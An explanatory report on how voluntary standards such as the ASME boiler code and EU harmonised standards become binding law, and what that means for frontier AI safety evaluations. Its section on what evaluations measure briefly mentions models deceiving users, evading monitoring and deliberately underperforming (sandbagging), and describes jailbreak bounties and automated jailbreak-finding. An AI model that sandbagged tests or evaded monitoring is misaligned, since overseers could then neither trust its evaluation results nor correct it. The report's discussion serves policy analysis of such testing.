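# How voluntary technical standards become binding law across borders, and what that implies for frontier AI safety evaluations

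## What makes a standard voluntary, binding or unavoidable

A technical standard is a document that sets common rules for making, describing or testing something, such as the thread of a screw, the strength of a helmet or the way a laboratory looks for pesticide in grain. Engineers, trade associations and international committees write most standards, and at first nobody has to follow them. Many later become law, often in countries that had no part in drafting them.

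Governments now face this process with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities under policies they wrote themselves, and some lawmakers have begun to attach legal duties to those policies. Whether and how soon the tests become binding in most of the countries that matter depends partly on legal mechanisms much older than AI.

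### Standards, regulations and tests

The usual definitions come from the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. It defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved for common and repeated use, and "with which compliance is not mandatory". A technical regulation has the same sort of content, such as product characteristics or production methods, but compliance is mandatory. The same text can therefore be a standard in one country and a technical regulation in another. Customs officers turn away imports that fail a technical regulation, as the Lao Trade Portal's *Technical Regulations* explains, but imports that fail a standard may still come in.

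Conformity assessment is the WTO's term for any procedure that shows whether a product meets a requirement. It includes sampling, testing, inspection and certification. Two countries can agree on how to test a product and still disagree about what result is good enough.

Companies follow standards because of legal obligation, legal advantage or commercial necessity, though a small manufacturer may notice little difference between the three. Suppose an engineering society publishes a drop test for bicycle helmets. Passing the test is a legal obligation if the law forbids the sale of helmets that fail it. Passing is a legal advantage if the law requires only that helmets be safe, and regulators presume that any helmet that passes is safe. A maker with an unusual design may then skip the test, but has to produce other evidence of safety and defend it. Passing is a commercial necessity if there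 is no law but the big shops stock only helmets that have passed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes examples of legal obligation and legal advantage that already exist for frontier AI. California requires large developers to publish a safety policy, with fines for breaking it. In the European Union, signing a code of practice is one way for a developer to demonstrate compliance with the law.

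### How a voluntary text acquires force

Incorporation by reference is the most direct way for a voluntary standard to become binding. A legislature or agency cites an outside document in a rule instead of reprinting it, and the document then binds everyone the rule covers. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* points out that a voluntary standard is not a technical regulation until a regulator makes such a reference.

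The European Union relies more on giving companies a legal advantage for following standards. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the company as meeting the matching EU requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

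Trade treaties put pressure on governments rather than companies. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* says its agreement strongly encourages members to base their measures on international standards. A government that departs from a standard may have to justify its decision to its trading partners.

Amending a treaty suits fields that already have one with technical rules attached. Under a procedure called tacit acceptance, an amendment binds all parties on a set date unless enough of them object, so a government that does nothing is treated as having agreed.

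Rules can also spread from a small group of governments. A few countries with large markets agree on a text, often without a treaty, and each writes it into its own law. Other countries then copy it because their companies do business with companies inside the group, or because the group penalises outsiders.

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without agreement between governments. It happens because companies find it cheaper to apply one set of rules worldwide, or because other countries copy the EU's rules.

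Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries keep their own rules but accept each other's test results or certificates, so an exporter tests once. Shared standards for laboratories make it easier to accept foreign results, and the International Trade Centre credits the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) with allowing mutual recognition.

### Three dates for measuring speed

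Three dates make it possible to compare how long standards in different fields take to become law. Publication is the date of the first voluntary text. First legal force is the date of the first binding law in a major jurisdiction. Cross-border reach is the date by which the rule is binding or unavoidable in most countries that matter, usually those that make or buy most of the product.

Suppose that the helmet committee began work in 1985 and published its drop test in 1990. A small province made the test compulsory in 1994, a major economy followed in 1998, and by 2012 most countries that make or buy helmets either required the test or had shops that insisted on it. If first legal force means adoption by a major economy, it came eight years after publication, and cross-border reach came after 22. Counting the province's law instead would shorten the first figure to four years, and counting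 from the start of the committee's work would lengthen the second to 27.

The last of the three dates takes the most judgement to set, because countries rarely adopt a rule at the same time and no law records when a standard became commercially necessary. Revisions add another difficulty, because the drop test that most countries required in 2012 might be the fourth edition, with little left of the 1990 text.

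### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Capability tests measure what a model can do, or help a person do, if nothing prevents it. Behaviour tests check, for example, whether a model deceives its users or evades monitoring.

One common capability test is the uplift trial. Researchers give people without specialist training a task relevant to making a biological weapon, such as planning one stage of the work. Some participants may use the model and others have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The uplift is the gap between the two groups' results. Anthropic ran such trials with novices on its early 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic also measured how far the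 model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered questions from LAB-Bench, an open-source biology question set. Developers compare results like these with a threshold fixed beforehand, and crossing it triggers stronger protections. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

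Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections work. Anthropic screens its models' exchanges with classifiers, separate programs that look for content about chemical and biological weapons, and pays outsiders through a "bug bounty" to find jailbreaks, techniques that get past a safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of building an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. The company built an automated attacker, compared its findings with those from the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. Because Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself, outsiders have to take the result largely on trust.

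Developers do much of the testing on their own models, but outside bodies have a growing part. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also gave it access to their models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or similar government body that tests advanced models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In all of these arrangements the outside tester needs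 the developer's cooperation.

Competent laboratories that drop the same helmet from the same height should get similar results. Scores on AI evaluations are less stable because they depend on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's ability, a process evaluators call elicitation. A model may fail a question asked bluntly but solve it after seeing a worked example or being told to check each step. Access to tools also affects the results. A model that can only write text may describe a software flaw, while the same model with a debugger and a copy of the target program can try an attack, read the error and try again.

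More compute allows longer reasoning and more attempts, and more attempts alone can greatly raise the chance of success. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent try, and success is easy to recognise, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 5% for one try and about 92% for fifty. Both figures describe the same model on the same task, and an attacker who can pay for fifty tries will care about the larger one.

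Tests can therefore easily underestimate what a model can do, and a result that was accurate at the time can become an underestimate later. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions, can make new protections necessary even if the model has not changed. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation and another on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Scores can also be too high, and the article on the OECD site mentions inflated results and test conditions unlike the real world. A binding standard for evaluations would have to specify the effort, tools and budget as well as the questions, and all of these would need revising as attackers' methods improve.

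### Where the voluntary texts came from

Conformity assessment needs a requirement to test against. In frontier AI, developers wrote the first requirements themselves, in published policies that link evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. These policies go by many names, and this report calls them frontier safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and still calls the policy voluntary. The UK government soon took up the approach in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which puts "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for developers. Under this practice, a company specifies thresholds and mitigations in advance.

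Publishing a framework became a shared commitment at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the full text, held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agree to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they chose them. If no mitigation can keep a risk below its threshold, they undertake "not to develop or deploy a model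 or system at all". The commitments on outside input are weaker. Companies should consider the results of independent or government evaluations "as appropriate" and take international standards into account.

Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said in the government's announcement that the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Compliance with the voluntary commitments was partial. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks, with none from six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

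METR compared the twelve and found nine recurring elements.

| Element of the framework | Present in how many of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment, such as limits on access | 12 |
| Accountability, through internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights, the files that make up the trained model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
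| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Set timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities during evaluations | 7 |

Most of these policies cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR found no conditions for halting development in the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although all four had made the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. Five of the twelve policies had no commitment to full elicitation of a model's capabilities, without which a low test score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

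Company frameworks that share elements can also measure risk differently. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High threshold compared the help a novice gets from the model with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's policy of the time depended on whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background. Google DeepMind's policy considered additional expected harm relative to a world without generative AI. The same test results could exceed one company's threshold but not another's, so a standards committee would have to choose a baseline rather than simply write down existing practice.

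Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. Phrases such as "may consider" left important decisions open, and they concluded that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores reflect what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do. The wording still matters to a legislator, because an inspector cannot enforce "may consider". By July 2026 five large developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026),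 a scorecard from an advocacy group, still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks had concrete thresholds and triggers but often did not state how a company defines risk, why it chose a threshold, or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards have been used for decades and handle those questions systematically, but they are abstract, and committees revise them more slowly than AI develops.

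Companies revise their frameworks quickly. Anthropic put three new versions into effect in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026. In August OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September Google added tracked levels below its red lines, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Which date counts as the publication date for frontier AI is therefore a matter of choice, as it is for the helmet. The first company's text dates from September 2023, and the first text that many companies signed dates from May 2024. A law that adopted either text would also have to settle whether later revisions count.

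## Boiler safety: private codes written into American law

American states have cited the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in their rules for about a century, and they have had to decide whether later revisions also apply. A boiler holds steam under pressure, so a weak seam or a careless operator can make it explode. Typical working pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to ASME's history *The True Harnessing of Steam*. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, the society's first decade. The federal government was reluctant to regulate industry, so standardisation was left to engineers and trade groups.

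### From the Brockton explosion to a common code

At 7:50 on the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, which employed more than 400 people. The roof fell in, the four floors collapsed onto one another and the wreckage burned with workers trapped inside, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). ASME counts 58 dead and 117 injured, though its history dates the explosion to 10 March.

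Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and had a state board write the rules. Ohio followed in 1911, and manufacturers who sold boilers in several states could expect different rules in each. ASME began work on a common code that year and published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915. Binding law came before the private code, which gave other states a ready-made text. The Massachusetts board may now write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization", under the Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*.

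Several states adopted the ASME code within a few years, and in 1919 state inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to coordinate enforcement. ASME now reports that 49 states and every Canadian province have adopted "various Sections" of the code by law, but coverage is uneven. In a table by the National Board (2024), Québec accepts only one section and Albuquerque, which has its own boiler rules, only two. The code had grown to more than 16,000 pages by its 2001 edition, and over 800 volunteers maintain it.

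Many jurisdictions also require ASME's certification mark, a stamp that only manufacturers with ASME's accreditation may apply. Rules published by the Kentucky Legislature require it on every new boiler and pressure vessel. Alberta requires ASME stamps on equipment from outside Canada, according to another table by the National Board (2024), so the mark also serves as proof of conformity for imports. More than a quarter of the companies with ASME accreditation to make pressure parts are outside the United States and Canada. In 2019 ASME counted 100 countries using the code, and *Countries accepting the ASME Boiler & Pressure Vessel Code*, a list by the German certifier TÜV NORD, has 113. Accepting a boiler built to the ASME code is a weaker commitment than requiring one, and many of these countries also have their own pressure equipment rules.

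### How a citation becomes law

Suppose a federal agency wants to make the 1990 helmet test compulsory through incorporation by reference. It first publishes a proposed rule that identifies the test by publisher, title and date, summarises it, and invites comments. Before issuing the final rule, the agency asks the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the government's daily journal of regulations, to approve the reference. The office checks the form of the citation and whether the agency has made the document "reasonably available to interested parties", a condition that the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) traces to federal regulations. The office does not judge the quality of the test. Once the final rule takes effect, the test has the force of law. If the committee publishes a better test in 1996, the 1990 text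 remains the law until the agency goes through rulemaking again.

The availability condition could be hard for safety evaluations to meet. A developer that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them, and some questions about biological weapons are dangerous to publish. An agency could perhaps cite a public testing procedure and keep the questions confidential, but companies would then be subject to a test they could not fully read.

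Congress and the White House both push agencies towards private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119, issued in its present form in 1998 and revised in 2016, favours "voluntary consensus standards" over "government-unique standards". It describes a consensus body's process as including open participation, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. A frontier safety framework that one company wrote for itself would not meet that description, whatever its technical merits.

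The *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database*, kept by NIST, the federal standards agency, has 20,071 records of such references in federal regulations, covering 8,463 different standards. The count excludes state and city law, as well as some large categories such as the Federal Aviation Administration's orders to fix unsafe aircraft.

States still regulate most boilers, but federal nuclear regulators have cited parts of the ASME code since 1971. They approve particular editions for particular plants. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code*, Illinois inspectors follow whichever edition applies to the plant they are inspecting. Two nuclear plants in the same state can therefore follow different editions of the code.

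### Fixed editions and "as amended" references

A fixed reference makes one edition of a standard binding and excludes later revisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation of National Standards* contains a model clause for the state's boiler rules, under which incorporated material "does not include any later editions or amendments". Federal rules allow only fixed references. An "as amended" reference brings in future revisions automatically. The Maine Legislature's 1957 bill, *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels*, called for the state's rules to conform "as nearly as practicable" to the ASME code, including its amendments and interpretations.

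Adopting a code "as amended" raises a legal problem of delegation. Legislators who adopt a fixed edition can read it and decide whether they agree with it. If they also adopt all future editions, a private committee can change the law without a state vote or public hearing, and the people it binds may not hear of the change. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court objected to a law that let the larger coal producers and their miners set working hours for the whole industry. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private parties whose interests could conflict with those of their competitors. Courts in many states have struck down open-ended references on similar grounds, though others have allowed them where the legislature chose a well-established body and kept the power to withdraw.

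Kentucky's old boiler rules required installers to follow the 2015 edition of the National Board's inspection code "or subsequent editions". The revision deletes those words and names the 2025 edition, so later editions will no longer apply automatically. Nebraska compromises on ASME's code cases, which permit materials and methods that the main code does not yet cover. It accepts each case on publication unless the chief boiler inspector announces an objection.

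Frontier AI would make it harder to choose between citing a fixed edition of a standard and citing it "as amended." Developers revise their safety frameworks so often that a fixed reference to one could be obsolete before the rule citing it took effect. An "as amended" reference would let a regulated company change its own legal duties by revising its framework. California's frontier AI law avoids the problem by requiring large developers to explain how they take standards into account, without making any particular edition binding.

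### How old editions stay in force

Fixed references can leave jurisdictions on old editions, as has happened with CSD-1, a smaller ASME standard that covers the controls and safety devices on automatically fired boilers. A table by the National Board (2026) gives the edition that each jurisdiction uses. New Mexico still uses the 1998 edition, and Wisconsin uses the 2009 edition. The latest edition cited in the Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* is from 2024, which puts New Mexico 26 years behind and Wisconsin 15. The table lists Oklahoma, Tennessee and Washington as "Current".

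Illinois is among the more diligent states with fixed references, and its rule adopting the 2024 edition took effect on 13 April 2026, so even a state that keeps up can be about two years late. An old edition can remain in force without anyone deciding it is better, because replacing it takes staff time and a formal proceeding. The table does not show whether New Mexico's boilers are less safe as a result, and owners there may well buy equipment that meets newer editions, but the rule requires them to meet only the 1998 text.

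### Paying to read the law

Many standards bodies fund their work by selling copies of their standards. When a government makes a standard binding, people may have to pay a private organisation to read the law they must obey. Critics argue that this violates due process, because people need notice of what the law requires, and the First Amendment, because they need to be able to discuss it. In 1980 and 2002, two federal appeals courts largely accepted that a building code becomes free to copy once it becomes law. Two others ruled in the 1990s that government use did not end the copyright in a guide to used car prices and a set of medical billing codes.

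The leading case began in 2013, when several standards bodies, including ASTM, which writes standards for materials and testing, sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had put thousands of standards online for anyone to download. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that non-commercial publication of standards "as incorporated by reference into law" is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The judges gave weight to the non-profit's educational purpose and the standards' legal force. They accepted that free copies would probably reduce demand but found the evidence of actual losses inconclusive. The ruling left the copyrights intact but protected the posting of 184 of the 217 standards at issue. In 2024, Public.Resource.Org agreed to take down 32 others.

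Another 2024 ruling that the Congressional Research Service describes concerned the Canadian Electrical Code, a private text that Canadian law incorporates. Gordon Knight had sold his own version of the code and lost a copyright case in Canada, then moved the business to Texas. When the Canadian standards body sued there, the appeals court accepted that the body's copyright was valid under Canadian law but applied American law to the copying, and Knight won. As a result, people could copy the code freely in Texas, where it was not binding, even though copyright protected it in Canada, where it was binding.

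In April 2026 another appeals court extended the fair use reasoning to a company. UpCodes, a for-profit start-up, publishes building codes for free and sells extra tools to subscribers. Its site included ten ASTM standards that became law in Philadelphia when the city adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which cites them. ASTM had since updated nine of the ten, so free access to the legally binding text mostly meant access to old editions. The court found that UpCodes would probably win on fair use, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). This was a preliminary ruling, and the judges had no figures for how much of ASTM's income came from standards that had become law, so the most important factual question in the dispute remains open. In a parallel European dispute, the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 for free access to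 certain harmonised standards.

Standards bodies reply that somebody has to pay for writing standards. In *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri* (2026), ASME's general counsel told a House subcommittee that sales and licences of existing standards fund new ones. The American Welding Society and SAE International, which writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, made similar arguments in ASME's *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026). Volunteers write much of the text, but the process still costs money, and a government that stopped relying on private bodies would have to pay for the expertise itself.

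The proposed compromise, the Pro Codes Act, would let a standards body keep its copyright after a standard is incorporated into law if people could read the standard online for free. The body could still charge for printing and downloads. In July 2024 the House voted 248 to 127 for an earlier version, two votes short of the two-thirds majority that the fast-track procedure required, according to congress.wiki's *Pro Codes Act*. Four senators reintroduced the bill on 19 March 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

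Standards bodies disagree about the Pro Codes Act largely because they earn their money differently. The National Fire Protection Association, which already offers free read-only access and charges for printing, supports it (HPAC Engineering, *NFPA Backs 'Pro Codes Act' to Preserve Standards Copyright Protection*, 2026). ASME writes mainly for industry and fears that a single local official could cite one of its standards and force it to give the text away. Libraries have the opposite objection, that the bill would confirm private ownership of legal texts (*Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act*). Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), two lawyers who support the bill, point out in *IBR and Fair Use* that it does not mention the fair use defence. UpCodes could therefore concede that ASTM's copyright is valid and still win on fair use.

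### The three dates

ASME published the first edition of its code in 1915, ten years after the Brockton explosion. The first states made it law within about four years, but the first federal citation for nuclear plants came only in 1971. The code's spread to other countries is harder to date. Canada's provinces made parts of it law, and by 2019 about half the world's countries used it, though most of them accept the code without requiring it.

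## European product standards and the presumption of conformity

A boiler maker must follow the ASME code wherever a state has written it into law. Most EU product laws, by contrast, do not require manufacturers to follow a harmonised standard, even after the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Complying another way is usually slower and more expensive, however, in some cases because of the law itself.

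### Requirements in law, detail in standards

In the 1960s and 1970s the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing detailed product specifications into its directives. Governments had to agree unanimously, so a directive could take years. The Council of the European Communities changed the method in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). Under the "New Approach", legislation sets only the essential requirements, such as a duty to protect users from moving parts, and standards bodies write the technical detail. The standards stay voluntary, but only manufacturers who follow them get the presumption of conformity. A 2011 regulation made an exception for construction products. If a cited standard covers one, the manufacturer must use that standard to declare the product's performance.

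The British minister Paul Channon, who attended the meeting, told Parliament that the change would "simplify and speed up" the setting of product standards (Hansard, 1985). The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards for Safety* lists 1,004 standards that the Commission had ordered for construction products by 2000, along with 95 for gas appliances and 19 for lifts. The same paper explains that legislators had to word the essential requirements so that authorities could enforce them directly. The law is therefore supposed to work even where no standard exists.

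### From request to citation

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* sets out the present procedure. The European Commission first issues a request for standards that lists the subjects and sets a deadline. It sends the request to one or more of three private organisations: CEN, which covers most products, CENELEC, which covers electrical ones, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. The organisations can refuse the request.

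If they accept, a technical committee drafts the standard. Its experts come mainly through national standards bodies, and the EU also pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. Commission officials may observe but not vote. The committee sends its draft out for public comment, called the enquiry, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. Once they approve a European standard, each must adopt it as a national standard.

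The Commission then assesses the resulting standard against its request and the law, a process it described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission often hires consultants for this, and their checklist requires tests that others can reproduce and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A safety evaluation of a frontier model would have trouble meeting the requirement for reproducible tests, because the score depends so much on the tester's effort and tools.

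If the standard passes, the Commission cites its number and title in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The Commission can also limit the presumption. When it cited EN 18031, a cybersecurity standard for radio equipment, in January 2025, it withheld the presumption from products that let users go without a password.

A member state or the European Parliament can later formally object if it thinks a standard falls short of the law. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Despite the presumption, inspectors can still act against a particular product that follows the standard but turns out to be dangerous.

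### A chainsaw that departs from the standard

EU machinery law requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts. For chainsaws, the harmonised standard EN ISO 11681-1 turns this and other requirements into specifications and tests for features such as the chain brake and front hand guard.

A company that follows the standard in full can test the saw itself, compile a technical file, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which lets it sell the saw throughout the EU. If the saw has a new kind of brake that the standard does not cover, the 2006 Machinery Directive does not let the company certify the saw itself, even if it is just as safe. The company has to submit a sample and its file to a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved by a national government, and ask for a type-examination certificate, which the body reviews every five years. Alternatively,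 the company can have a notified body approve and monitor its whole quality system. The regulation that succeeds the directive keeps this distinction for chainsaws.

Most machines are less strictly regulated. The maker of an ordinary lathe can certify it without a notified body, whether or not the maker follows a standard. A maker that doesn't follow one still has to show in its technical file how the design meets each essential requirement, and after an accident an inspector will probably compare that design with the standard. A maker that followed the standard has much less to explain in both cases.

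Before EN 18031, nearly all manufacturers of the radio equipment concerned had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body, according to Adam Leon Smith, a commentator on AI standards. Citation of the standard gave them a cheaper way to comply with the same law.

The EU's AI Act contains both arrangements. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications or identifies people from their faces. A company that makes a facial identification system must have a notified body assess it unless the company has applied harmonised standards. A company that makes a CV-sorting tool assesses its own system either way, so applying a standard gives it legal certainty but does not change whether it needs an outside examination. How binding a voluntary standard is therefore depends largely on what the law requires of companies that do not apply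 it.

### International standards in European law

The chainsaw standard EN ISO 11681-1 is both European (EN) and international (ISO). Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, CEN and ISO can give the drafting to one organisation and hold parallel votes on the same text. CENELEC and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the electrical counterpart of ISO, have a similar arrangement under the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016. About a third of CEN's standards and roughly three quarters of CENELEC's are identical to international ones.

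Through these agreements, a text that American, Japanese or Chinese engineers helped to write can become a European standard and, once cited, give a presumption of conformity in EU law. A draft that CEN leads can also become an ISO standard, which countries outside Europe then adopt or cite in their own regulations. A manufacturer in Brazil may therefore follow a text with European origins without dealing with EU law.

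Some non-EU countries also belong to CEN and CENELEC. Britain's standards body, BSI, is still a member, and in July 2026 it announced EN 18286, a quality management standard for the AI Act, in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), so Britain has a national standard that supports an EU law it never adopted.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allows harmonised standards to use ISO or IEC texts only if these are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach. The Commission had already examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as a possible basis for the Act's quality management rules. It rejected the standard because the Act and the standard differed on the meaning of "risk" and the aims of the management system. ISO management standards generally treat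 risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 themselves. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* calls it "home-grown" and says it overtook a separate draft they were developing with ISO and IEC. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has extra work to do for the European market. EN 18286 may spread less easily than the chainsaw standard because CEN and CENELEC tied it to the articles of one law.

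### Two rulings on private rule-making

The EU's Court of Justice has twice had to decide the legal nature of harmonised standards. In the earlier case, James Elliott Construction had bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to lay under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the rock swelled and cracked the building, and the builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier. A harmonised standard covered this kind of rock. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private organisation, and whether the standard's tests decided the dispute.

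In October 2016 the Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. It reasoned that the standard implements the law's essential requirements and that the Commission requests the standard, monitors its development and publishes its reference. In the dispute over the builder's contract, however, the Irish courts could accept evidence other than the standard's own tests, and the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the rock was of the quality that Irish sales law required. The presumption governs a product's access to the market and does not stop private buyers from suing.

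If harmonised standards are law, people have a strong claim to read them without paying. Public.Resource.Org, the American non-profit that fought ASTM over copyright, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court agreed in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). The judges relied on the 2016 ruling and on the principle that people must be able to find out what the law requires. They did not decide whether copyright protects the standards, which leaves open whether people who obtain the texts may republish them.

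Together the rulings make the Commission answerable for standards it does not write. After the 2016 judgment it revised its guidance and moved citations of standards to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. But it maintains that it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal objectives. That division of responsibility may be reasonable for a chain brake, but a standard for CV-sorting software may have to set the largest acceptable difference in error rates between men and women, which engineering alone cannot determine.

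Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the committee drafting the AI standards. It wants the committee to publish its minutes and members' affiliations, and it wants consultants to name their clients. The European Commission replied that the rulings apply only after citation, so drafts and minutes are not yet law. It also argued that applying its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies and their expertise.

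On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint because the results are on a platform that requires a login, the Commission has no affiliation data of its own, and the independents may include the consultants whose clients the complainant wants to know. It is also hard to tell from a headcount who writes the text.

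European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

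### Why the AI standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. Meeting that deadline would have given companies over a year to prepare before the main high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. Shortly before the deadline the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

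In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC told Euronews that they would probably finish the standards in 2026 (Kroet, 2025). The Commission still issued a revised request on 23 June 2025 with a deadline of 31 August. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, the quality of training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. MLex reported in *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) that several key people involved in the work opposed this departure from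 normal consensus.

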